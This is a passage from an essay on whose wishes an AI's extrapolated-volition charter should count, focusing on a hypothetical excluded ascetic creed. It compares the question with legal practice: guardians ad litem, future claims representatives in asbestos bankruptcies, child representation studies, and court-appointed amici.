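Moret would count future beings only once they exist. At each moment the AI would act on the extrapolated wishes of everyone then alive, and newcomers would join the base as they appeared. He rejects the more obvious rule of counting everyone who would exist after a given action, because the AI could then create huge numbers of digital minds with easily satisfied wishes and do very well by pleasing them. His own rule lets existing beings decide who comes into existence. That prevents the mass creation of such minds, but it does little for the ascetics' descendants. If the living majority stops anyone from raising children in the faith, no such descendants will ever join the base.

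Moret is unsure whether anyone should try to build his version of CEV. An AI that aimed to care for digital minds might create vast numbers of them and then misjudge how much they suffer. Pushing for his version could also provoke a backlash from people who prefer ordinary CEV and leave nonhumans worse off.

### People who cannot protest

The absent cannot withdraw their support, which helps explain why builders might settle on living humans. Yudkowsky thinks "everyone now alive" is a Schelling point, an option people can agree on without much bargaining because it stands out.

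A reader's comment on the Arbital page disputes this with five hypothetical people who make different proposals. Alice would weight every living person equally, while Bob would include every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, wants weight to follow present influence. Dennis would count every human who has ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, would count the people who would have existed in future generations. The commenter thinks none of these stands out enough to end the argument. If the aim is to avoid conflict, it would be more natural to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to break the agreement. Equal weights would give almost every researcher, investor and regulator a reason to break it, because they would lose most of their current influence.

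A rule designed to keep the support of powerful people gives no reason to include toddlers. Yudkowsky therefore needs his other reasons for including small children and uncontacted tribes, and those reasons are hard to confine to humans. Moret points out that animals are powerless too, so a builder who ignores them is also being a jerk. The ascetics' descendants, like today's children, would live in the future that the AI shapes. Simplicity does not settle whom to include, since, as Moret says, extrapolating a single person would be simpler.

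Yudkowsky's rule may still be the best that people could agree on. If every group insists on adding the beings it cares about, the groups may end up fighting over who controls the AI, which could be far worse for everyone. This gives the excluded a reason to accept the compromise, but it doesn't show that the compromise is fair.

Yudkowsky's 2004 paper contains a better argument for counting people without power. He imagines members of al-Qaeda who are building a superintelligence and are cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. He asks what he would advise them to do, then follows that advice himself. They cannot expect him to extrapolate only the wishes of Muslims, so they would advise him to include the whole world. The charter's delegates could reason the same way. If the ascetics were writing the charter, the delegates would want them to count people who think pain should be abolished,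 so the delegates should count the ascetics now. This argument does not depend on anyone's ability to retaliate. It also covers the unborn, since the delegates would not want a charter written by ascetics to ignore the delegates' own descendants.

### Removing the selfish

Some wishes look like poor candidates for any base. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, doubt that AI should follow human preferences, and mention sociopaths and sadists. Yudkowsky discusses a harder case on the Arbital page, which he calls the "selfish bastards" problem. Suppose that 90% of humanity, even after full reflection, would happily create artificial people and hurt them. The builders could hardly hand over control for the sake of fairness, because the result would be so unfair to the artificial people. He suggests the following procedure:

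1. The AI extrapolates the wishes of everyone on Earth.
2. It extrapolates the wishes of the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contribution, and lets them approve or reject the first result as a whole.
3. If they reject it, the AI starts again with everyone, but removes the parts of people's extrapolated minds that would ignore others if they had unchecked power.
4. The contributors vote on the new result. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down safely.

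Yudkowsky sees poetic justice in the removal, since people who think it acceptable to act without regard for others cannot complain when the builders do the same to them. In 2004 he was stricter, writing that programmers could refuse to run CEV but could not adjust it to get a result they liked: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." The fallback goes beyond an off switch because it changes whose wishes count.

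Even a small malicious group could do great damage under the wrong rules. Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with the following example. Suppose people bargain over the future, and a lottery makes one of them dictator if they fail to agree. Suppose also that 1% of them sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If any other winner would create heaven, the lottery's expected value for the other 99% is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. That is worse than nothing, so they would give up the entire future to avoid the lottery. Yudkowsky concludes that bargaining must not start from such a lottery, which changes the rules without excluding anyone.

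Nobody speaks for the people whom the fallback removes. They cannot dispute the AI's prediction about them, and the contributors vote only on the overall result. The point about poetic justice is persuasive if the prediction is correct, but the people removed are the most likely to notice if it is wrong. For example, the AI might predict that ascetics with unchecked power would force pain on others. An excluded ascetic could explain, if asked, that her creed values only pain that a person freely chooses.

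The rule's wording is also ambiguous. It removes minds that "would not bother to extrapolate others' volitions or care about their welfare". The charter's delegates care about the ascetics' welfare, but they are banning the creed without finding out what its followers would want. Depending on the meaning of "or", the rule might remove the delegates. An advocate could raise such questions before the contributors vote. Similarly, Nick Bostrom has imagined a parliament in which delegates speak for rival moral theories.

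### Caring about people without sharing their values

Most animals and their human sympathisers both want the animals not to suffer, but the ascetics and the delegates disagree about whether suffering is bad. A delegate who cares deeply about the ascetics and thinks that pain ruins a life may therefore be the ban's strongest supporter, and asking her to care more would not help the creed.

In *Being nicer than Clippy* (Clippy is an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that being nice to those whose values differ from ours means giving their preferences some weight in their own right. If aliens do not want us to kill them, that is itself a reason not to. He imagines a kind, law-abiding sect whose members spend their money on paperclips and fill their garages with them. Other people may think this a waste, but liberal societies normally leave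 such people alone. Carlsmith calls the wish to interfere in what is properly someone else's business a "meddling preference".

Carlsmith rejects the view that we should simply satisfy everyone's preferences, because it gives the wrong answer about sadists and about people who might never exist. He also thinks parents may not torture their children, even in their own living room. On his approach, delegates who find voluntary pain pointless could still have a reason to let adults seek it, while forbidding painful rites for children. To draw that line fairly, they need to know what the ascetics do and who consents to it, and a sympathetic delegate who has never met an ascetic is unlikely to know.

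## Guardians ad litem

Judges face the same difficulty when a lawsuit affects someone who cannot take part in it. Instead of relying on their own sympathy, they can appoint a guardian ad litem (Latin for "for the suit") to protect the interests of that person, called the ward. A guardian ad litem has authority only in that case, whereas an ordinary guardian may control a ward's money, home and medical care for years. A guardian ad litem usually joins a case that other people have started, while a next friend starts one in the absent person's name.

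### From appointment to discharge

American judges can appoint guardians ad litem for people who do not exist yet. *Guardian ad litem for unborn persons*, a 1968 section of the Michigan Compiled Laws, covers the procedure in two paragraphs.

A judge may appoint a guardian ad litem when an unborn person might become entitled to property that the case affects and nobody present can properly protect that interest. Any party can ask for the appointment, or the judge can make it without being asked. The guardian only has to be "a suitable person", which leaves the choice to the judge.

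A lawyer can ask an ordinary client what he wants. The guardian cannot ask her ward, so the statute gives her general authority to hire lawyers and take any step his interest requires. She knows whom she represents but not what he would count as his interest. This rarely matters in a property dispute, because almost everyone would rather inherit more than less.

The judge may award the guardian reasonable pay, which becomes part of the costs of the case, and may remove her without notice if that seems best for the ward. Otherwise her job ends when the case does. The judgment binds the unborn person as if he had taken part. He cannot dismiss a bad guardian or complain about her, so he depends on the judge to notice the problem.

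Wisconsin's *Guardian ad litem for persons not in being or unascertainable* (2022) gives judges a wider power. They may appoint a guardian in any case, whether or not it concerns property, for people who do not exist or whom nobody can currently identify. They need only have reason to believe that those people's interests require one.

California's rule, section 373.5 of its Code of Civil Procedure, covers unborn, unidentified and unknown people, but only in cases that affect property. Dan Farber, a law professor at Berkeley, explains in Legal Planet's *Appointing Guardians to Represent Future Generations* that courts use it when the existing and future beneficiaries of a trust have conflicting interests. He suggests that judges might also use it in climate cases, since climate change could destroy coastal land in which future people have an interest, but admits that this may stretch the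 wording too far.

The differences in wording would matter to the ascetics' descendants. Under Michigan's or California's wording, they would need a possible claim to property. They arguably have one before the vote, because the delegates might still give the creed a territory. After the vote, the delegates could answer that the descendants have no claim to defend, so their guardian would have to start work before the decision. Wisconsin's wording avoids this difficulty and would also cover living believers in hiding, whose names nobody can list.

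### Mullane and the unknown beneficiaries

The best-known case that such a guardian has fought began in 1947, when Central Hanover Bank and Trust Company asked a court to approve its accounts for a pooled trust fund. New York let trust companies pool many small trusts into one fund because managing each one separately had become too expensive. The bank had opened its fund in 1946, and 113 trusts with nearly three million dollars between them had joined. Approval would end every claim that the beneficiaries might have against the bank for mismanaging the fund during the period the accounts covered.

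The court appointed Kenneth Mullane as special guardian for everyone, known or unknown, who had an interest in the fund's income and did not appear. It appointed a second guardian for everyone with an interest in the capital. No beneficiary came forward. The bank had announced the case only through a notice in a local newspaper, printed once a week for four weeks, which listed the trusts but not the beneficiaries.

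Mullane argued that the court could not bind people who had not been properly notified. He lost in three New York courts, then won in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co.* (1950). Justice Jackson wrote that "process which is a mere gesture is not due process". The bank had its beneficiaries' addresses on file and had written to them when it first invested their money, so it could write to them again.

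Mullane's victory did much less for the people who most needed a guardian. The Court accepted newspaper notice for beneficiaries whom the bank could not trace and for those whose interests were future or merely possible. The Court reasoned that nothing else was much more likely to reach them, and that constant searches would use up the savings that made the fund worthwhile. It also reasoned that all the beneficiaries wanted an honestly managed fund, so a successful objection by anyone who received a letter would help the others. The ascetics' descendants cannot count on this, because nearly everyone else the charter affects would be content to see them lose.

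Jackson noted that nobody required Mullane to contact his wards, or apparently expected him to, since that would have cost as much as having the bank do it. He also noted that the court could take Mullane's fees out of the beneficiaries' money, so they might pay for a fruitless contest conducted "in their names but without their knowledge".

Still, Mullane's argument that the court should try harder to find absent clients is a good first argument for anyone who represents them. The ascetics' guardian would have to adapt it, because letters to known believers could lead the police to them. She should instead ask the delegates to broadcast the news widely and give believers a safe way to reply.

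### When companies nominate their opponent

A guardian's independence is harder to maintain when absent people compete for money with those who are present, as in American asbestos bankruptcies. People who breathe in asbestos may not fall ill for many years. If the company responsible goes bankrupt in the meantime, it wants to settle all its liabilities at once, including those to people who do not yet know they will be ill.

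Since 1994, section 524(g) of the US Bankruptcy Code has allowed a company in bankruptcy to set up a trust to pay present and future asbestos victims, after which the court forbids anyone to sue the company itself over asbestos. The prohibition is valid only if the court has appointed a legal representative for the future victims, known as the future claims representative. The representative takes part in negotiating the company's bankruptcy plan and can object to unfair terms.

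Judge Krause (2022), in *In re Imerys Talc America, Inc.*, explains why future victims need their own representative. People who are already ill will probably collect before the money runs out, so they have little reason to worry about fraudulent claims and may prefer a quick, lenient review of everyone's paperwork. People who fall ill decades later need a strict review so that some money remains for them.

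More than 14,000 people had sued Imerys, a talc company. A few months before it filed for bankruptcy in February 2019, it engaged a lawyer, James Patton, to negotiate for future claimants. Imerys paid him, but his contract required him to be loyal only to those claimants. Imerys then asked the bankruptcy court to appoint him officially. The US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, wanted the judge to consider other candidates. Some of Imerys's insurers doubted that Patton was independent of the company, and the judge raised the separate problem that his firm also worked for insurance companies in other asbestos litigation. After Patton disclosed more, including a barrier inside the firm between his team and the one working for insurers, the judge appointed him.

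The insurers appealed to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware. Krause, writing for the court, rejected the test used by several lower courts, under which a candidate only had to be "disinterested". That test suits professionals who serve everyone with a stake in the bankruptcy, but a future claims representative has to take sides. She must be independent of the company and the other parties, have undivided loyalty to the future claimants, and be able to argue effectively for their best interests. This is close to what courts require of a guardian ad litem, but Krause avoided the title because a future claims representative, unlike a guardian, cannot bind the people she represents. The court upheld Patton's appointment and left judges free to decide how to run the selection.

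The Justice Department had already challenged how these representatives are chosen. It first objected in the bankruptcy of Duro Dyne, where the U.S. Trustee complained that the nominee's future opponents had selected him and had paid him before the bankruptcy began. In the 2019 Fairbanks case in Georgia, according to Judge Bonapfel's opinion, the Trustee argued that a company should not "handpick its adversary". The Trustee also pointed out that the same law firms repeatedly appeared in asbestos bankruptcies. Lawyers who hope to be appointed again have some reason to be accommodating.

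These objections have mostly failed. Bonapfel agreed that a representative must meet the standards for a guardian ad litem, but he appointed the nominee of the company and the creditors. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Standards for a Future Claimants' Representative Are Those for a Guardian Ad Litem* reports that he counted earlier service in the role in the nominee's favour. In the Duro Dyne appeal, which the Institute also covered, another judge held that a court may consider the company's candidate and nobody else.

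The stricter standard in Imerys does not seem to have stopped debtors from nominating the representative for future claimants. According to Mealey's *Talc Debtor's Nominee For FCR Approved By Bankruptcy Court* (2023), a New Jersey judge approved the nominee of the talc supplier Whittaker, Clark & Daniels despite objections from the US Trustee and a committee of claimants. In a more recent Florida case, The Stephan Co. and a committee of asbestos claimants filed the *Joint Motion for Entry of an Order Appointing David Neier*, although future claimants may have reason to distrust both.

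A reasonable defence of the practice is that negotiating before the bankruptcy saves time and legal costs, and someone has to represent future claimants in those talks. Few people have the experience. On a 2010 list of 29 of the largest asbestos trusts, seven people each served as representatives for two or more trusts, and Patton has served for six. It is hard to tell whether company nominees get worse terms for future victims. Francus (2026) observes in *Representing the Mass in Mass Tort Bankruptcy* that scholars have closely studied who represents the plaintiffs in class actions and how much they earn, but know very little about representation in bankruptcy.

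The delegates have as much reason as a bankrupt company to want a quick settlement and an agreeable opponent. They could easily reduce suspicion by inviting exiled ascetics and scholars of the creed to nominate candidates, and by paying the guardian from a fund they do not control.

### What the guardian should argue for

Nearly everyone agrees that a person with an asbestos disease needs money. In other cases the guardian must first decide what counts as a good result for her ward, and she can use one of three standards.

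Under the best-interests standard, the guardian asks what would be good for the ward, as she or the court judges it. The ward's wishes count as evidence and may carry great weight, but other considerations can outweigh them. Under substituted judgement, she asks what the ward would decide if he were able to, and looks for the answer in what he has said and how he has lived.

The third standard, will and preferences, comes from the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. Article 12 recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires safeguards that respect a person's "rights, will and preferences". In General Comment No. 1 (2014), the UN committee that monitors the convention interpreted the article to mean that governments should stop appointing people to decide for disabled adults and should instead help those adults make and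 communicate their own decisions. If a person's wishes remain unclear after serious efforts to determine them, the committee says supporters should follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences" rather than their own idea of the person's best interests.

The substituted judgement and "will and preferences" standards often lead to the same answer, but they can differ when, for example, a woman with dementia resists a treatment that she would have accepted before her illness. A guardian who uses substituted judgement may consent based on her earlier views. The UN committee would give much more weight to what she expresses now, and would not want a guardian to make the decision for her at all.

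### In re E.G.

Jehovah's Witnesses believe their religion forbids them to accept blood. In 1987 doctors diagnosed leukaemia in E.G., a 17-year-old Witness whose case the Illinois Supreme Court decided in *In re E.G.* (1989). Dr Stanley Yachnin told a judge that she would probably die within a month without transfusions. With transfusions and chemotherapy, about 80% of such patients go into remission, although only 20 to 25% survive in the long term. E.G. and her mother, Rosie Denton, refused the transfusions, but Denton authorised every other treatment.

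The state asked the court to find that Denton had neglected her daughter. At the first hearing, Yachnin testified that E.G. understood the consequences of refusing transfusions and that her maturity and sincerity had impressed him. Jane McAtee, a lawyer employed by the hospital that wanted to treat E.G., agreed that she was competent. The judge then made McAtee temporary guardian with power to consent to the transfusions on E.G.'s behalf, and McAtee consented.

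By April the transfusions had made E.G. strong enough to testify. She explained that she did not want to die and was refusing them for religious reasons. When she learned that the transfusions would go ahead, she had asked the doctors to sedate her first. She told the court it seemed as if "everything that I wanted or believe in was just being disregarded". A psychiatrist judged her to be as mature as someone aged 18 to 21. In May the judge accepted that she was mature and had reached her decision independently, but still thought it was in her best interests to have a guardian who would consent. The judge also encouraged her to appeal.

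The Illinois Supreme Court decided E.G.'s case about two years after doctors gave her blood, when she was already an adult. It held that a minor can refuse medical treatment if there is clear and convincing evidence that she appreciates the consequences and can exercise an adult's judgement. A judge must still weigh her right against the state's interests in preserving life, protecting third parties, preventing suicide and maintaining the ethical integrity of the medical profession. If E.G.'s mother, Denton, had wanted the transfusions, her view would have counted heavily against her daughter's. The court cleared Denton of neglect but did not decide whether E.G. had been mature enough to refuse, because E.G. no longer needed a ruling.

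Substituted judgement would have supported her refusal, since she had stated her wishes clearly and explained them under questioning. A guardian who followed her will and preferences would also have supported it. The UN convention might not have helped her, however, because the committee's rejection of best interests applies to adults and Article 7 makes a child's best interests a primary consideration.

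The best-interests standard led the trial judge to the opposite result only because the judge put survival above obedience to God. A guardian who was a Jehovah's Witness could have applied the same standard in good faith and refused the transfusions. The standard cannot be applied without an account of what is good for people, and in practice that account comes from whoever is using it.

There is still a serious case for the trial judge's decision. Children often hold their parents' beliefs without having had much chance to question them, and if E.G. lived, she could later decide whether to keep her faith. The Supreme Court shared this concern, and required strong proof of maturity because a foolish decision could deprive a minor of "a long and fruitful life". The argument is most persuasive for a small child and weaker for E.G., who was months from adulthood and whom every expert witness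 considered competent.

Adults have more protection. *Authorization of Involuntary Blood Transfusion for Adult Jehovah's Witness Held Unconstitutional*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, describes an Illinois woman whose doctor and several state lawyers persuaded a court to let a guardian consent for her. The Illinois Supreme Court later held that this had violated her right to practise her religion, but she too had already received the blood.

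In another case, on the Illinois Courts website, Darlene Brown, a pregnant adult, refused blood transfusions. A judge made a hospital administrator the temporary custodian of her foetus, with the right to consent to transfusions for Brown herself. An appeals court held that the judge had been wrong to do so. In all three cases, people who wanted to override a believer's refusal had a court appoint a representative who would agree with them.

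### A guardian for the ascetics

Suppose the delegates appoint a guardian for the unborn ascetics and tell her to argue for their best interests. Like the delegates, she thinks that pain ruins lives, so she concludes that her wards will be better off if the creed disappears, and she supports the ban. Nobody has acted in bad faith, but both sides of the hearing now want the same outcome, and the official record will show that the ascetics had a guardian. Unlike E.G., who could contradict McAtee from the witness stand, the ascetics cannot object.

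A best-interests guardian can represent her ward well when they broadly agree about what is good, as they usually do about money or injuries. When the delegates propose to exclude a value system, the dispute is about what is good, so a guardian who adopts the delegates' answer concedes her ward's case before the hearing starts.

Substituted judgement suits the creed's founder, whose many writings a guardian can quote and a critic can check, but the descendants have left no record of what they want. In *Curran v. Bosze* (1990), a father wanted his three-year-old twins tested as possible bone-marrow donors for their half-brother, Jean Pierre, who had leukaemia. The father and Jean Pierre's guardian ad litem, who both needed the twins' consent, argued that the twins would give it if they were old enough to decide. The twins had their own guardian, who called the father as an adverse witness.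 The Illinois Supreme Court refused to guess what such young children would have wanted.

A dissenting judge in E.G.'s case in the Illinois Supreme Court repeated a wider criticism of substituted judgement, that it is a "self-satisfying fiction" to say an incompetent patient has exercised her right to refuse treatment when a surrogate has plainly made the decision. The criticism is a little unfair when the patient has left good evidence of her wishes, because the surrogate can then follow her wishes or go against them. It applies fully to the ascetics' descendants. A guardian also cannot use the UN committee's "best interpretation" of their will, because they do not have one yet.

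She can, however, answer the narrower question of what people would want from the charter if they held this creed. She does not need to predict how many descendants there will be or whether they will keep the faith. She can look at how ascetics have lived, what they have asked of governments and where they have disagreed. A scholar of the creed can then tell the delegates whether she is wrong.

Some people born in ascetic communities will not hold the creed and may need protection from those who do, so the same guardian should not speak for both. The court in *Mullane* appointed separate guardians for people with an interest in the fund's income and those with an interest in its capital, since an investment can favour one group over the other. The delegates could likewise appoint a second guardian for children in the ascetic territory, and tell her to argue for their best interests. The concern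 for immature patients in E.G.'s case would support her if she asked for a minimum age for painful rites or a guaranteed right to leave.

### Evidence from children's representatives

Lawyers who represent children in American child-protection cases must also choose whether to argue for a child's best interests or her stated wishes, and researchers have measured some of the results. Federal law requires someone, not necessarily a lawyer, to represent the child and recommend what is in her best interests. Some states also appoint lawyers who argue for what the child says she wants.

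The Washington legislature paid for a trial in Grant and Lewis counties that gave a specially trained lawyer to every child who entered emergency care from September 2017 to August 2019. The lawyers argued for the children's stated wishes and legal interests. The Washington State Center for Court Research's *Evaluation of the Washington State Dependent Child Legal Representation Program* (2021) covers 1,451 children, of whom 434 had these lawyers. The others entered care in the same counties during the previous two years, or in the comparison counties, Douglas and Whatcom, during either period. This design let the researchers check whether outcomes changed more in Grant and Lewis than in the comparison counties.

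Children with the new lawyers were about 45% more likely to return to their parents. Their rate of moves between placements was 30% lower, and their rate of school changes outside the normal progression was 65% lower. Many of the comparison children probably had a best-interests guardian, so the study gives a rough idea of what a lawyer for the child's own wishes adds. But the researchers did not assign children at random, and something else that changed in Grant and Lewis in those years may have affected the results. Although similar results with other comparison counties make this less likely, the researchers acknowledged that their method might not isolate the programme's effect.

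The legislature then decided to extend the programme to the whole state. By October 2025 it had served 3,220 young people and operated in 20 of Washington's 39 counties, according to Partners for Our Children's *Evaluation of the Washington State Children's Representation Program 2025* (2025). The remaining counties will join between 2030 and 2032.

Orlebeke, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the QIC-ChildRep Best Practices Model Training for Attorneys Representing Children*, tested whether training makes children's lawyers more effective. They randomly assigned 264 lawyers in Georgia and Washington to receive the training or carry on as usual. The trained lawyers attended a two-day course, followed by about two and a half years of coaching and group meetings, and learned six skills, the first of which was to "enter the child's world". Courts allocated cases by rotation, and the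 lawyers represented 4,274 children in all.

On average, children with trained lawyers were no more likely to reach a permanent home in either state. But among Washington children who had a lawyer during their first six months in care, those with trained lawyers were 40% more likely to reach one within that time. There was no such difference in Georgia. Washington's lawyers take instructions from the child, while Georgia's did a mixture of that and best-interests work. Orlebeke and colleagues suggest that lawyers whose main job is to make their own recommendation may take less naturally to training in listening to children.

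That is plausible, but other differences could explain the result. Washington's lawyers volunteered, whereas judges enrolled Georgia's, and the Washington group attended far more of the coaching. Their clients were also older, averaging 11 years old against 6 in Georgia. And since the benefit appeared only in one subgroup in one state, it could partly be luck.

Researchers know much less about how faithfully these lawyers speak for children. QIC-ChildRep, the University of Michigan centre that designed the training, expected trained lawyers to be better at understanding and advocating their clients' wishes, but found no measurable difference. One likely reason is that lawyers in Washington were already used to taking instructions from children. In the earlier Washington study, the researchers wanted to interview the children but had trouble getting consent from their guardians. They completed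 only one valid interview, with a boy who was very satisfied with his lawyer.

Both studies count outcomes such as a return home or a change of school, which most children, parents and officials would judge similarly. The ascetics and the delegates share no such standard, so they would disagree about whether a guardian who won the right to practise painful rites had succeeded. A better test would be to ask believers who came forward later whether they recognised the case she had made for them as their own.

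## Court-appointed amici and others who speak for a position

A guardian for the unborn ascetics cannot ask her wards what they want, but anyone can read what their creed teaches, so she might do better to argue for the creed itself. Courts already hear from people in a somewhat similar role. An amicus curiae, or friend of the court, argues in a case without being a party to it. Most amici are interest groups that volunteer because they want one side to win, but a court can also appoint a lawyer as amicus to make an argument that nobody else will.

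An appointed amicus has no client. The court tells her which position to defend, and after that nobody instructs her. She normally cannot appeal, because only parties can, and the judgment does not bind her as it would an outsider who had joined the case as a party.

Speaking for a person and speaking for a view can require opposite things. Suppose the delegates offer the living ascetics an amnesty if the creed gives up its claim to a territory. Their lawyer has to put the offer to them, and if they are tired of hiding, she should accept it. An advocate for the creed has nobody to ask, and her job is to explain why the creed deserves a territory, so she would fail at it if she traded that argument away. If half the ascetics renounced the creed, their lawyer would change her case to suit them, while the advocate would give the same speech. The advocate might also praise believers who defied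 the police, which a lawyer with clients still in the country would be foolish to do.

### Defending an abandoned judgment

The US Supreme Court appoints an amicus mainly when the side that won in a lower court stops defending the ruling. In *Pepper v. United States*, the Justice Department had persuaded an appeals court that a judge who resentences a prisoner may not give him credit for good behaviour since the first sentence. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the department agreed with Pepper and suggested sending the case back. The justices instead appointed a lawyer, Adam Ciongoli, to defend the appeals court's ruling, as Frost explains in *Academic round-up*.

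The US Constitution lets federal courts decide only "cases" and "controversies", which normally means disputes between real opponents. *To Decide or Not to Decide, That is the Question* (Morrison, 2021) describes what the Supreme Court has done when an opponent was missing. In *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), the justices settled the constitutional questions although neither side had argued them. In *Muskrat v. United States* (1911), they refused to decide. Congress had authorised some claimants to Native American lands and funds to sue the government over a law, but the rival claimants, who stood to lose, were not in the case.

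The charter's delegates have the same options. They could decide about the ascetics without hearing any defence, or appoint someone to present one. They could also follow *Muskrat* and leave the creed's place open until believers can safely appear. Waiting would do little harm if the territory is a galaxy that nobody can reach for a very long time.

Appointing an amicus does not settle whether a court should decide the case. Morrison wants the justices to consider what kind of question the parties agree on and how the answer would affect people outside the case. He thinks they should have declined to decide *Seila Law* (2020), in which both sides agreed that a law protecting the head of a consumer agency from dismissal was unconstitutional. The appointed amicus had also urged them not to decide it.

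Goldman, in *Should the Supreme Court Stop Inviting Amici Curiae*, is more sceptical of these appointments. Writing in 2011, he counted 43 since 1954, about two every three years, and asked whom these lawyers were representing if the winners no longer wanted their victories. Often they helped the Court with something it had to get right whatever the parties wanted, such as the limits of its jurisdiction. But Goldman thought parties are entitled to give up some arguments, and the Court should not revive those to reach a question it finds interesting. By his criteria, 15 of the 43 were probably ill-advised.

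Frost traces the disagreement to different ideas of what courts are for. If courts exist to declare what the law means, a missing opponent matters less and an amicus can fill the gap, but if they exist to resolve disputes, an amicus keeps alive a dispute that has ended. The delegates at the charter meeting are making rules for everyone, including people who have never quarrelled with them, so the meeting resembles a court that declares the law, and Goldman's objection is weaker there.

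### Who gets appointed, and how often they win

Katherine Shaw, a law professor, published a fuller study in 2016. In *When Appointing Friends of the Court, Justices Are Friendliest Toward White Men*, Liptak (2016) reports that Shaw identified 59 lawyers whom the Court had invited, 19 of them in the previous decade. All but one of the last 26 had clerked for Supreme Court justices. Women received about 10% of all the appointments. The work is unpaid and can take months, but it may establish a young lawyer's career. Shaw compared the system to patronage and suggested that the Court take applications from any qualified lawyer.

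Empirical SCOTUS's *The Invitation List* (2018) searched the Supreme Court's orders for one standard phrase and found 51 invitations to amici. Appointees who defended the lower court lost far more often than they won, and the average majority in these cases was seven of the nine justices. One exception was John Roberts, now Chief Justice, who won unanimously as an appointee in 1989, although the Court disavowed the decision less than ten years later.

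The low success rate is weak evidence about the quality of the advocates. The government usually abandons a ruling because its lawyers think the ruling is wrong, so the appointees start with the weaker argument. An appointment also isn't a sign that the judges are undecided.

The Court has recently used the practice much more. It appointed five such lawyers in its 2024–25 term, compared with a historical average of one or two (Howe, *Justices appoint lawyer to argue restitution case in the fall*). By May 2025 it had appointed three more for the following term. It added a fourth, Roman Martinez, when the Federal Election Commission declined to defend limits on party spending (Washington Examiner, *Supreme Court will consider walking back campaign spending limits even further*). Judging by Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Supreme Court Round-Up* (2026) and the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated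 party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), none of the four rulings they defended survived.

| Case | Appointed amicus | Ruling below | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Barrett v. United States* | Charles McCloud | One fatal robbery can bring two convictions under overlapping gun laws | Reversed in part |
| *Bowe v. United States* | Kasdin Mitchell | Federal prisoners may not repeat a claim in a second motion for relief | Vacated |
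| *Ellingburg v. United States* | John Bash | Compulsory payments to victims are not criminal punishment | Reversed |
| *NRSC v. FEC* | Roman Martinez | Congress may limit what parties spend in coordination with their candidates | Reversed |

The Court has continued to appoint amici, including two former clerks to Justice Alito in 2026. In May it chose Anthony Dick to defend a 1993 precedent on sentencing that the Justice Department no longer supported (Wise, 2026, *Supreme Court Taps Ex-Alito Clerk To Defend Sentencing Deference*). In June it chose Brian Barnes to defend a Texas court's refusal to give a prisoner credit towards an early transfer (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Court Taps Ex-Alito Clerk to Argue in First Step Act Case*).

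Trial judges can also appoint amici when they suspect that the two sides are not really opposed. President Trump sued the Internal Revenue Service, an agency of the government he leads, for damages over the disclosure of his tax returns. In April 2026 the judge sought an amicus's help in deciding whether the dispute was genuine, according to Federal Tax Procedure's *Judge in Trump Return Disclosure Damages Mega-Suit Appoints Amicus* (2026). The charter meeting would have the same problem if the delegates chose the defector to speak for the ascetics, because she supports the ban.

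An amicus may also argue for something that no party wants. In 2024 Christopher Michel defended a ruling that left in place the conviction and death sentence of Richard Glossip, an Oklahoma prisoner, although the state's attorney general agreed that the courts should set them aside. Howe's *Outside attorneys appointed to argue in two cases* lists this with several other appointments from the same term. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial in 2025. Michel's argument helped test the case for a new trial, but if he had won, Glossip would have borne the consequences.

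### Bob Jones University

The best-known appointment of this kind concerned a religious belief. Bob Jones University, a Christian institution in South Carolina, taught that the Bible forbids interracial dating and marriage. It admitted no Black students until 1971 and continued to forbid interracial dating after that. The Internal Revenue Service decided in 1970 that racially discriminatory private schools could not be tax-exempt charities, and it withdrew the university's exemption. The university sued and lost in the appeals court.

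Before the Supreme Court heard the case, the Reagan administration concluded that Congress had not authorised the tax authorities to deny such exemptions, and it was ready to restore the university's. Neither side still defended the judgment, so the justices appointed William Coleman to defend it. Coleman, a former transport secretary, chaired the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, and had worked on *Brown v. Board of Education*, the case that ended legal segregation in public schools.

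In *Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983), the Court agreed with Coleman by eight votes to one. Chief Justice Burger wrote that an institution whose conduct violates established public policy is not charitable, whatever its religious reasons. The university could keep teaching its doctrine but lost the tax advantage. Justice Powell agreed with the result but worried about the reasoning, because tax exemptions also encourage "diverse, indeed often sharply conflicting, activities and viewpoints".

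Coleman argued for the exclusion, because the excluded university was present with its own lawyers and the government had moved to the university's side on the main question. A court appoints an amicus to supply a missing argument, which may belong to the stronger side or the weaker one. With this method, a court would appoint someone to defend the ascetic creed if the delegates all wanted to ban it, or to defend the ban if they all backed down and agreed to admit the creed.

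The people who depended most on Coleman were also absent from the case. Morrison considers the case one of the easiest in which to justify an appointment, because countless students at schools with similar policies would otherwise have lost benefits that Congress intended, and nobody in the case represented them. Coleman was not their lawyer and could not have settled for them. They benefited because his position suited them, and an amicus who defended the ruling on narrower grounds might have won without helping them as much.

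The children in the ascetic territory are in a similar position. An amicus who argues only that the creed has earned a place in the charter might not mention them, which is a reason to keep the separate guardian proposed for them earlier.

### Hearings in secret

Governments sometimes want to use evidence that the person it concerns may not see. In such cases, the United States and Britain both let an outsider with security clearance take part, but an American amicus speaks for a set of values rather than for a person, as a British special advocate does.

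The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves American foreign intelligence surveillance, and for decades it heard almost exclusively from the government. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 required its judges to keep a pool of at least five potential amici. A judge must appoint one when an application raises a new or significant question of law, unless the judge finds that an appointment would not be appropriate. The amicus can argue for privacy and civil liberties or explain the technology. The amicus does not represent the people under surveillance, who usually don't know the case exists.

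A 2024 amendment extended the presumption to the court's yearly review of surveillance under Section 702, which lets the government collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. The judge can still decline, for example if an appointment would cause undue delay.

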